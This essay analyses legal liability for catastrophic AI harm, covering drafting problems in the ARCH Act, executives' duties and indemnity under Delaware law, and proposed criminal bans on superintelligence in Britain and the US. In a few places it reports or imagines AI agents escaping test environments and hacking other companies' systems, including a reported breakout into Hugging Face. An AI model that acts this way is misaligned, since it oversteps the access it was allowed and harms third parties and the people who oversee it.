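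The word "violation" causes similar trouble, because section 5 only imposes liability and doesn't prohibit anything. Yet victims must have suffered harm "from a violation of §5", and the attorney general can seek up to $5 million for each violation. If a disaster that killed 100 people counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. If each death counted as a violation, it would be $500 million. There is no cap if the disaster disrupted critical infrastructure. SB 1047 instead allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's non-labour training costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a developer with $1 billion in such costs could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for its first violation. Weil objected that training cost is a poor measure of danger, and preferred a penalty based on risk.

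The undefined term "high-capability AI model" appears in the rule for released weights and in the exclusion for single-task models. A company sued over weights it had published could argue that its model was only a "frontier" model. The numbering of the definitions also skips from (3) to (5), so the term may be left over from an earlier draft. Replacing it with "frontier AI model" throughout would solve the problem.

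The act does not mention punitive damages, which ordinary law generally allows only for malice or recklessness. Weil proposes them for near misses, which by definition fall short of a catastrophe. To adopt his proposal, the act would also need a second, lower threshold for accidents that revealed a much larger danger.

The act also does not require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay a judgment. Weil has long paired insurance requirements with strict liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), announcing his February talk, lists strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

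An earlier model bill, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), combined civil liability reform with permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. According to thezvi's commentary *RTFB*, developers of the riskier systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, and the regulator could have made insurance a condition of the permits. A developer that could not get insurance might then have been unable to start training, whereas under the ARCH Act it could go ahead uninsured.

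## Making executives pay damages

A company's leaders normally do not have to pay its debts, which is an obstacle to making the leaders of an AI company fear for their own money. Delaware's version of this rule matters most because most large American companies incorporate there. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* frees shareholders from the company's debts unless they are liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts".

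### Existing ways to reach an individual

Victims can sue an executive who personally took part in the wrong. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a parent company is always responsible for its own actions. It also quoted an earlier ruling that the federal law on toxic waste stops individuals "from hiding behind the corporate shield" when they take part themselves. An AI executive who ordered staff to switch off a safeguard before a release could be liable on the same principle. Victims would find it much harder to sue an executive who set an ambitious goal and left the details to others, because they would have to show that he was careless himself.

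Victims and other creditors can also ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay. The usual ground is that the shareholders misused the company, most notably for fraud. In *Bestfoods*, the appeals court refused to pierce the veil because the parent and its subsidiary kept separate identities and the parent had not used the subsidiary to commit fraud. A well-funded AI developer that keeps proper accounts gives a court little reason to pierce the veil. Even if a court did so, an executive who owns no shares would not normally be liable.

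Directors and officers also owe the company itself a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf in a derivative suit, can sue. Any damages go to the company, so the people its product injured receive nothing directly.

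The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) confirmed that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The judge held that officers must look for red flags in their own areas and either deal with them or report them upwards. Nor can they ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. On this reasoning, a head of research who hid from the board that his AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems would probably breach this duty.

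Such claims rarely succeed, because the shareholders must prove bad faith. The D&O Diary (2023) reports that another Delaware judge rejected the scooter maker Segway's attempt to hold an officer liable under a lower standard. The McDonald's suit lasted only five more weeks. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the judge dismissed the whole case because the decision to sue an officer belongs to the board, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors were unfit to make it.

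In August 2026, the same court dismissed an oversight claim against Boeing's directors and officers. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, conclude that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after widely reported events. A few claims get further. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one that the court declined to dismiss in September 2025. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, but the parties settled before the judge ruled. According to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the trial was perhaps the first of its kind against a director of a public company.

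*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards are already exposed to liability if their companies use AI systems that improve themselves. That may be right where a board ignores warnings or breaches of the law. But building AGI is legal, so a board that openly decided to do it would be making a business decision, which courts protect even when it turns out badly.

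### Aguirre's clause for executives

Appendix C of Aguirre's plan would make the company strictly liable, but victims could sue executives directly only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. To recover damages from the chief executive, victims would therefore need evidence of what he knew, which warnings he received and what he did about them.

How much a plaintiff would have to prove depends on the meaning of "gross negligence", which Aguirre does not define. In injury law, many states use the term for an extreme departure from reasonable care. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in the McDonald's case that in Delaware company law it means conduct close to recklessness, which is harder to prove than criminal negligence. If a court used the Delaware meaning, an executive who sincerely but foolishly believed that his system was safe would probably owe nothing.

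Aguirre's clause could even reduce executives' liability. Under existing law, an executive who takes part in a wrong can be liable for ordinary carelessness. A court might read the clause as replacing that rule with one that requires more than ordinary carelessness. A statute should state that the new liability adds to existing liability.

Suppose a chief executive has $800 million that creditors could seize and expects the project to earn him another $200 million. If a catastrophe happens, victims have a 10% chance of proving gross negligence. Even if he were certain of a catastrophe, his expected loss would be $80 million, less than his expected gain, so the clause would never stop him on financial grounds alone. Under strict liability, with victims winning half the time, he would hold back if he put the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

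Most people fear ruin more than they value a second fortune, so the real thresholds would be lower. The New England bankers who took fewer risks when their own money was at stake are evidence of this. But an executive who takes reasonable care owes nothing, as under any fault-based rule, so the clause encourages him to run the project better but gives him very little reason to cancel it.

A legislature that wanted a careful executive to cancel his project could make executives strictly liable up to a limit, such as half their wealth. He would then still lose a great deal if the project caused a catastrophe, but would not face a debt he could never pay.

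### Does the ARCH Act cover executives?

The ARCH Act may treat executives more harshly than Aguirre does, though it never mentions them. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any person that controls the company, "is controlled by" it or is under common control with it. The control must operate "through day-to-day managerial authority" over how the company builds, tests or releases its AI models. The definition excludes passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members without that authority.

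American statutes usually use "person" to mean human beings as well as companies. The exclusion of individual board members supports that reading here, because it would be unnecessary if the definition covered only companies. A chief executive who meets the definition is strictly liable for the whole catastrophe, together with the company, however careful he was.

His lawyers would reply that statutes and contracts often use this language about control to describe corporate groups. Section 6 of the act uses similar words about a "parent, subsidiary, or affiliate". A judge might well hesitate to bankrupt individuals without a clearer instruction.

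The words "is controlled by" cause another problem. An engineer on the training team works under the company's day-to-day managerial authority over training, so a literal reading of the act makes her a frontier developer who could owe billions. A court would presumably avoid that result, but the easiest way is to hold that the clause covers only companies, which would also exempt the chief executive.

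*Bestfoods* offers a better model. CPC International had owned a chemical subsidiary whose plant in Michigan polluted the soil and groundwater. Federal law made anyone who "operated" the plant liable for the clean-up. Cannon and Michaels (2003) quote the Supreme Court's definition, under which an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", including decisions about complying with environmental rules. The Court held that the lower court should have asked whether CPC ran the plant, rather than whether it ran the subsidiary.

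The ARCH Act combines these two questions, because it requires control of the company through authority over its models. The table shows who would be covered if "person" includes individuals, and who would be covered under an operator test rewritten for AI.

| Person | ARCH Act | Operator test adapted to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who approves training runs and releases | Probably covered | Covered |
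| Chief executive who leaves all AI development to others | Doubtful: runs the company, but not through authority over its models | Probably not covered |
| Head of research | Doubtful: has authority over the models, but may not control the company | Covered |
| Outside director with no role in development | Excluded | Not covered |
| Founder who controls the votes but takes no part in development | Probably excluded | Not covered |
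| Engineer on the training team | Covered on a literal reading | Not covered: does the work but does not direct it |

For individuals, a drafter could therefore replace the control clause with one covering anyone who "manages or directs the training, evaluation or release of a frontier AI model". To stop chief executives from escaping liability by delegating, the clause could treat them as having this authority whether or not they use it.

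The operator test might lead executives at an AI lab's parent company to avoid the lab's safety decisions, because taking part could expose them to liability. In *Bestfoods*, the case against CPC continued because of evidence that one of its officials had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. A statute could reduce this problem by exempting people whose only role was to advise on safety or to object to a release.

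### Who actually pays

Even if a court orders an executive to pay damages, the company will often pay them for him. Under section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company may indemnify a director or officer for legal costs, settlements and judgments in suits by outsiders. He must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. Losing the case does not by itself show that he acted in bad faith.

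Indemnity would weaken Aguirre's clause considerably, because Delaware law distinguishes gross negligence from bad faith. An executive found grossly negligent could still qualify for indemnity if he was judged to have acted in good faith and to have reasonably believed that he was not acting against the company's interests. Directors whom the victims have not sued, lawyers appointed by those directors, or the shareholders normally make that decision. The company can also pay his legal costs as they arise, provided he promises to repay them if he turns out not to qualify.

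Delaware is stricter when the company itself is the injured party. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that a company cannot indemnify its leaders for judgments in derivative suits. Otherwise the company would reimburse executives for the damages they owed it.

Charter clauses that excuse officers from paying damages have a narrow effect. Delaware companies have been able to adopt them since August 2022, and Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* calls the equivalent protection for directors "ubiquitous". But these clauses only excuse leaders from paying the company or its shareholders, and never for bad faith. For officers, they do not apply to derivative suits at all. Gallagher, an insurance broker, lists the officers covered as those in posts such as chief executive and chief financial officer, the best-paid executives, and those who consent to be identified as officers, so a head of research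 may not qualify. The clauses do not limit claims by victims, so a statute that lets victims sue need not change them.

A Delaware company may buy its leaders insurance even against liabilities for which it could not indemnify them. It may also use a captive insurer, a company set up to insure its owner. The captive must exclude deliberate crime or fraud, knowing violations of law and illegal personal profit, once a court has finally established them, but it need not exclude gross negligence.

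The ARCH Act's ban on indemnities does not apply to promises made by a frontier developer, so the company's promise to pay its own chief executive's damages remains valid. Read literally, the Act could void an outside insurer's policy for an executive who counts as a developer, as well as the company's own insurance. The executive would then lose the insurance but keep the company's indemnity, which is the larger source of money.

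To make executives pay, a legislature would have to forbid the company and its affiliates from covering the judgment, whether by contract or voluntarily, and forbid insurance for at least part of it. The ban should not cover legal defence costs, because innocent executives also need lawyers. Such bans are workable, since federal banking rules already stop banks from indemnifying or insuring their officers against civil penalties that banking regulators impose.

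A state would find it harder than Congress would to make executives pay damages themselves. Delaware gives its Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over indemnity claims under its company law, and the ARCH Act makes forbidden indemnities unenforceable only in the courts of the state that passes it. If California passed the act with a broader ban on indemnities, an executive could still ask a Delaware judge to order the company to pay. California could respond by penalizing any developer that paid.

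### Tracing a $2 billion judgment

Suppose victims of an AI disaster win a $2 billion judgment against a chief executive who has $800 million in reachable assets. His company is solvent, and its directors' and officers' insurance pays up to $250 million. The first four rows show what happens if the victims have a judgment only against him.

| Arrangement | Company pays | Insurer pays | Chief executive pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
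|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity and insurance | $1.75 billion | $250 million | Nothing | None |
| Indemnity, no insurance | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Insurance, no indemnity | Nothing | $250 million | $800 million | $950 million |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| Neither, but the company is also liable and pays the victims | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | None |

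Only the indemnity changes how much the chief executive loses. Insurance of $250 million reduces the victims' loss, but he loses everything with or without it. The same policy would fully cover a $200 million judgment against him, so a ban on insurance matters more for smaller disasters. In practice the insurer might pay nothing, because standard directors' and officers' policies usually exclude claims for deaths, injuries and property damage.

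The last row shows a gap that a ban on indemnity would leave. If the company and its chief executive are jointly liable, victims can collect everything from the company, and most would. The company could then recover his share from him, but its board might choose not to. A statute could close this gap by making him pay a fixed part himself, say the first $100 million, before the company pays the rest. Victims would lose nothing, because the company would remain liable for anything he failed to pay.

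The executive might still avoid some of the loss. The company could raise his salary in advance to compensate for the risk, and he could file for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy does not cancel debts for "willful and malicious" injury, but the Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that this exception does not cover injuries inflicted recklessly or negligently. Bankruptcy could therefore cancel a judgment for gross negligence under Aguirre's clause, unless Congress changed the rules. Some campaigners prefer criminal penalties partly because a company cannot serve a prison term for its chief executive.

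### Fairness, caution and records

It seems unfair to take someone's savings over a disaster that he tried hard to prevent. This is partly answered by the fact that he chose to run the project and would have kept the profits, which is persuasive for a founder who stands to make billions, but much less so for a salaried head of research. As Simpson Thacher recount, the judge in the McDonald's case explained that people can err even when they are diligent and loyal. But the law's usual tolerance for business mistakes protects leaders from their own shareholders, who chose to invest, so it doesn't settle whether leaders should pay the victims of an AI disaster, who made no such choice.

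A more practical worry is that cautious leaders would resign and less cautious ones would replace them. Personal liability would not deter people who think catastrophe is impossible or people with few assets. The resignations could give campaigners against AGI a temporary slowdown, but the projects that continued would have less cautious leaders.

Politicians may also respond to the threat of resignations by reducing the liability. In the mid-1980s, American companies struggled to buy insurance for their directors. Lipton (1986), in *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification*, told clients that a pending Delaware bill would do much to solve the problem. Delaware passed it, and Delaware companies have since been able to use charter clauses to excuse directors from some liability.

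Personal liability could also discourage record-keeping. If victims have to prove that a chief executive ignored a warning, he has a reason to ask his staff not to put warnings in writing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible frontier developers. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), lawyers at the firm similarly describe documented good-faith monitoring as a defense against *Caremark* claims, which allege a breach of the oversight duty. Matera (2026) adds that when companies use AI for oversight, good faith becomes harder to demonstrate but courts get richer records to judge it by.

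Records of warnings help executives who act on them but become evidence against those who ignore them, so the executives most in need of deterrence have the most reason to avoid keeping records. Strict personal liability would reduce this problem because executives would be liable even without proof that they had been warned. A legislature that kept Aguirre's standard could instead require developers to record test results and staff objections, and let courts presume gross negligence if the records were missing.

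### Taking back pay

An alternative is to reclaim executives' pay, which avoids most of the difficulty of collecting a judgment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already requires listed companies to recover bonuses based on incorrect accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong, and forbids the companies to indemnify them for the loss. A similar rule for AI could require companies to withhold part of every senior leader's pay for ten years and cancel it if one of the company's systems caused a specified amount of harm. Nobody would have to prove gross negligence, and the company would still hold the money.

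Deferred pay deters executives better if it is cash held by an independent trustee than if it is company shares. A catastrophe would probably make the shares worthless anyway, so cancelling them would add little to the penalty. Shares also rise in value if the company wins the race to AGI, which gives the executive a reason to speed up development.

A clawback can take only what the executive has been paid, which limits its use for prevention. Suppose he would earn $200 million from the project and lose all of it in a catastrophe. Even if he thought a catastrophe was 90% likely, he would expect to keep an average of $20 million, whereas he would earn nothing by refusing. To make him refuse, the rule would also have to put at risk money he had before the project began. Founders who draw little salary would have to deposit some of their existing wealth.

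## Making executives criminally liable

A prison sentence avoids most of the difficulties of collecting money from an executive. A legislature can also make it a crime to build a system, so that prosecutors can act before a catastrophe. But they have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including something about the executive's state of mind.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Suppose a ferry captain leaves port with the bow doors open, and passengers drown. If he wanted them to die, he acted intentionally. If he was practically certain they would, he acted knowingly. If he realised the doors might be open and sailed anyway, he was reckless. If he didn't think to check, though any competent captain would have, he was negligent. Serious crimes usually require at least recklessness.

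Few leaders of AI companies want to cause a catastrophe, and some don't believe one is possible, so an offence that required intent to harm would rarely apply to them. A legislature can instead punish recklessness, or ban the development itself, so that intent to build the system is enough. It can also punish managers for violations they could have prevented, as American food and drug law does.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

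Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and shipped some that were mislabelled or adulterated. He had no personal part in the shipments, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). It held that Congress could place the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. His staff told him that a vice-president was dealing with it, but the inspectors found rodents there again in 1972. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors need only show that a manager's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and that he failed to do so, although a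 manager has a defence if he was powerless to prevent it.

The sentences in the best-known cases have been short.

| Case | Violation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich (1943) | Mislabelled and adulterated drugs | A fine and 60 days' probation |
| Park (1975) | Rodents in a food warehouse | $250 in fines |
| Purdue Frederick (2007) | Marketing that understated how addictive OxyContin was | Probation and community service for three executives, who also paid $34.5 million between them |
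| Synthes (2011) | Unauthorized trials of a bone cement, during which three patients died | Five to nine months in prison for four executives |
| DeCoster (2015) | Eggs contaminated with salmonella, which may have made 56,000 people ill | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine for each of two executives |

The DeCosters, a father and son who ran an egg producer in Iowa, argued that the Constitution did not allow prison for a violation they had not known about. An appeals court rejected this argument two to one in 2016. One judge in the majority agreed only because he read *Park* as requiring negligence and thought the DeCosters had been negligent.

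This doctrine would make it much easier to convict the head of an AI company, because prosecutors would have to prove what he had the power to do rather than what he knew. But courts have accepted it partly because the penalties are light. A first offence under the food and drug law normally carries at most a year in prison. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned an unregistered machine gun, the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require proof that the owner knew what kind of gun he had. A statute that imposed 20 years without proof of a guilty state of mind would therefore have to be very explicit about omitting that requirement, and would still invite a constitutional challenge.

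The doctrine also needs a clear rule that the company has broken. An inspector can tell whether a warehouse has rats, but AI law has few standards that are as easy to check.

### Offences and penalties in the British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. MPs often propose private members' bills like this one to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel writes that the bill will force the government to face the threat.

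The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's draft, which predates the bill's introduction, so their wording or numbering may have changed. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quote from the introduced bill is almost identical to the draft's.

Clause 7 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Work designed to improve a precursor skill, such as hacking, counts as facilitating it. An executive who orders a better hacking model for the army therefore commits an offence even if he thinks superintelligence will never exist. Meaning to produce benefits or following a voluntary safety code is not a defence.

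Clause 7 also covers activities carried out with reckless disregard for the risk of developing superintelligence. English courts normally treat defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the fire would spread.

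Clause 8 is stricter. It covers someone who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have given it. An executive could therefore be reckless about a risk he never thought about, which is closer to what lawyers usually call negligence. A sincere but unreasonable belief that the project is safe does not protect him. This is an advantage over damages for anyone who wants to stop development, because damages do not correct a developer's underestimate of the risk. Clause 8 may still not deter an overconfident executive much, since he will also expect a jury to find his confidence reasonable.

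The clearest offence is in clause 14, which prohibits intentional work on automating AI research and carries the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. But it has a large gap, because AI research counts as automated only if no human specified or approved the objectives, designs or methods before each important stage. A company could avoid the offence by letting its agents propose every experiment and having a manager sign off on each stage. The draft's test excluding "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement applies only to the precursor skills, and should be extended to automated research.

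An individual convicted of any of these offences can go to prison for life. Judges must consider the offender's level of control, any senior authority, precautions taken and cooperation with investigators. A company can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £40 billion, that would be up to £4 billion plus £5.5 million a day. By comparison, the highest fines under the European Union's AI Act are €35 million or 7% of turnover (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The court must also confiscate the relevant model weights, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

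Under clause 38, these penalties apply only if a substantial part of the steps involved takes place in Britain, although an executive abroad commits an offence if he directs such work. The American head of a company with a research team in London could avoid the law by moving the project to California.

### Who is "wholly or partly responsible"?

Clause 22 extends each offence to any individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it. The other person can be a company. Prosecutors would have to prove the company's offence, but the clause does not require them to prove anything about the individual's state of mind. Instead, she has a defence if she can show all of the following:

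- She did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence.
- She could not reasonably have known that she was doing so.
- She took all reasonable steps to make sure that she was not.

Suppose a court finds that a London company committed an offence by running a training programme designed to make its model better at hacking. The table shows how clause 22 would apply to three people connected with the programme.

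| Person | Why clause 22 applies | Chance of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who approved the programme | Responsible for the company's offence | None, because he intended the work |
| Safety researcher who tested the model between rounds of training | Her results showed the engineers what still needed improvement | Poor, because she knew what the programme was for |
| Manager at a cloud supplier who rented the company its computers | The computers contributed to the offence | Good if the customer lied and he made proper checks; poor if he suspected something and kept quiet |

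The chief executive would be in a better position if he had forbidden work on hacking and his head of research had done it in disguise. He would still have to show that he had taken all reasonable steps, such as having someone outside the research team review training plans. This resembles *Park*, except that the executive would risk life imprisonment rather than the short sentence Park risked.

The law's treatment of the safety researcher is hard to justify. Because of the word "might", she loses the defence if she could have known that her work might contribute to an offence, and a specialist in dangerous capabilities can hardly deny that. Staff at several AI companies have publicly backed the American ban on superintelligence. One of them, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), warned that it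 could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". If a researcher in Britain said this and kept her job, prosecutors could use the statement as evidence that she knew of the risk. A colleague who had never thought about the subject would have a better chance of using the defence. Judges could give the researcher a lighter sentence, but a drafter should exempt people who only tested for dangers or warned about them.

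Clause 22 applies only to individuals, so prosecutors could not use it against the cloud company. They would have to prove that the company itself had intentionally or recklessly facilitated superintelligence. A cloud company that suspected a customer of an offence would also have to report it or face a civil penalty.

### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

An executive who faces a life sentence has a strong reason to hide an accident. The draft tries to counter this by requiring the Home Secretary to create a scheme for people to report their own accidental or unintended results. Only those who had already taken specified precautions would benefit. People who gave useful information about somebody else's offence could also have their liability reduced, if they came forward before they were under investigation. Competition authorities use a similar offer to break up cartels, because each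 member has to worry that another will confess first.

Aviation has a well-established scheme of this kind. American pilots who break a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty if they report it to NASA within ten days. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, and it spares pilots nothing worse than a fine or a suspended licence. AI executives facing prison would need stronger protection before they trusted such a scheme.

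For whistleblowers, the draft requires anonymous channels to law enforcement, creates an offence of retaliation, and grants immunity to those who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, while the offences that carry life sentences are in Parts 2 and 3. A court might read the clause broadly in view of its purpose, but no lawyer could promise an employee that it would. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would solve the problem.

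The offences take effect three months after the bill becomes law, but the Home Secretary has six months to create the self-reporting and whistleblower schemes. For up to three months, an engineer who reported her own mistake could be prosecuted without the protection of either scheme. The offences should not take effect until both schemes are running.

Two cross-references also need correcting. Clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence of ignoring the required precautions is in clause 13(9). Clause 18 refers to clause 14(1), but clause 14 has no numbered subsections.

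### The two American bills

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, which probably explains why accounts of its status differed. The first announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", while Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee.

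The sponsors have since narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their first summary included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition now covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The permanent ban is therefore less likely to cover AGI as Aguirre defines it.

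The penalties also apply to anyone who breaks the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development. For a campaigner against AGI, the pause matters more than the ban, because executives could go to prison for continuing their current work. The pause would last until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which companies could develop advanced systems with the department's approval.

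Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Ganglani takes this to include, in principle, the researchers who build the systems. Tom's Guide describes a narrower group: certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who act recklessly. If Tom's Guide is right, an ordinary employee would be at less legal risk than under the British bill.

The sponsors compare the sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law does set a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power develop them, but the minimum for making an atomic weapon without authorization is 25 years. Compared with that minimum, the bill is lenient for something its sponsors consider a threat to human survival.

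For companies, the penalty in the bill is the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Shareholders would lose the company's future profits, which are most of what an AI developer is worth, even if nobody had been hurt, whereas a damages claim can only follow an injury. Dissolution would not destroy the technology, however, since the staff could join a competitor and a buyer could acquire the model. The bill reduces this danger by allowing the government to confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

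According to MeriTalk, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Murphy, would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. In both criminal cases and civil suits, the test of a developer's fault would be whether they had reason to know an agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards. The bill would not prohibit anyone from developing AI.

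The bill would fill a gap left by the existing hacking law, which requires intentional access. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, which could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Under the bill, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do, and the main dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is a negligence standard, which is unusual for a crime that can lead to prison.

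Murphy says that the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". But the developer is normally a company, which cannot go to prison. Unless the bill names executives, prosecutors would have to prove that one of them took part in the offence or persuade a court to apply *Park*. Even then, executives could protect themselves by paying for better safeguards, so the bill would give them little reason to abandon general autonomous AI.

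### How individual offences have worked

Britain has already tried to make executives criminally liable for reckless decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created an offence that can send a senior banker to prison for up to seven years. Prosecutors must prove that he took or agreed to a decision, or failed to prevent it when he could have, knowing that it might cause the bank to fail. They must also prove that his conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in his position, and that the decision caused the bank to fail. The offence took effect in March 2016, and no prosecutor appears to have used it.

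Few British banks have failed since then, so the lack of cases doesn't show that the offence is useless. It may have made bankers more careful. But an AI offence with the same elements would be at least as hard to prove, and would apply only after a disaster. The superintelligence bills avoid this by punishing development itself.

Parliament introduced the senior managers regime at the same time. Each senior manager at a bank has a document listing his responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban him if something goes wrong in his area that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. These penalties are not criminal. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked many customers out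 of their accounts.

Those are small sums for senior bankers, and cases against them have been rare. The regime may still have changed behavior. About 95% of the firms surveyed by the Bank of England's regulator in 2020 thought it had changed behavior for the better, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The regime's most useful feature for AI is the list of responsibilities. If a developer had to name in advance the person in charge of containing its agents, that person couldn't claim after an escape that it was somebody else's job.

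American food and drug cases have produced more convictions. The five cases in the earlier table involved eleven people, six of whom went to prison, none for longer than nine months. Prosecutors have brought other cases, but prosecutions remain uncommon compared with the number of violations. Long sentences have required proof that the defendant acted knowingly. In 2015, Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received 28 years for knowingly selling contaminated food in a case linked to nine deaths.

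The OxyContin case suggests that mild penalties may not change even the company involved. Three executives of Purdue Pharma, the drug's maker, pleaded guilty in 2007, but in 2020 the company admitted to further crimes that had begun in 2007. Enforcement also depends on the government of the day. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging criminal enforcement of regulations, especially where the offence requires no guilty state of mind.

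Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. A 1% chance of a 20-year sentence averages out to about ten weeks in prison. Most executives would fear prison more than that average implies, and the threat might be enough to stop one who already had doubts. But an executive who believed his company was about to make the most important invention in history might accept the risk.

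### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits, or that gives police and prosecutors too much discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been deciding how dangerous a crime was by imagining a typical version of it. A judge would have to speculate much more to decide whether an unfinished model could disempower humanity.

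Ganglani makes a similar objection to the American bill's restrictions on precursors, which include systems that improve their own design. He points out that self-improvement "is not a binary switch", since even an automatic software search for better training settings is a weak form of it.

The bill's supporters can answer that courts are more tolerant of vague rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers and regulators before they act. Requiring proof of recklessness also helps by protecting anyone who makes an honest, reasonable mistake. The new department could tell companies in advance which systems need approval. But courts are less tolerant of vagueness when the penalty is prison, so the definition would still need measurable tests.

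British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, although they can declare it incompatible with human rights. The draft addresses vagueness by having the Home Secretary prescribe precautions. The minister must first give Parliament a statement explaining which danger each precaution addresses and how it is supposed to work, and must then review that statement at least every six months. A developer that followed the list would have a reasonable idea of its legal position. However, ignoring the precautions is punishable only by a fine, whereas the much vaguer offence of recklessly risking superintelligence carries a life sentence. A drafter who wanted to rely mainly on clear rules would allow prison for executives who deliberately ignored the precautions.

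### The burden of proof

On its face, Clause 22 makes individuals prove their own innocence. The argument for this is that an executive knows better than any prosecutor what steps he took. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted such a rule for employers, partly because they had chosen to enter a regulated business and did not face prison for the offence.

That reasoning is hard to apply here because the offence carries a possible life sentence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case with the same possible sentence, the House of Lords preferred to read a similar defence as requiring the defendant only to produce some evidence. The prosecution then had to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. A court would probably read clause 22 the same way, and the bill could say so explicitly, as the Terrorism Act 2000 does for several of its defences.

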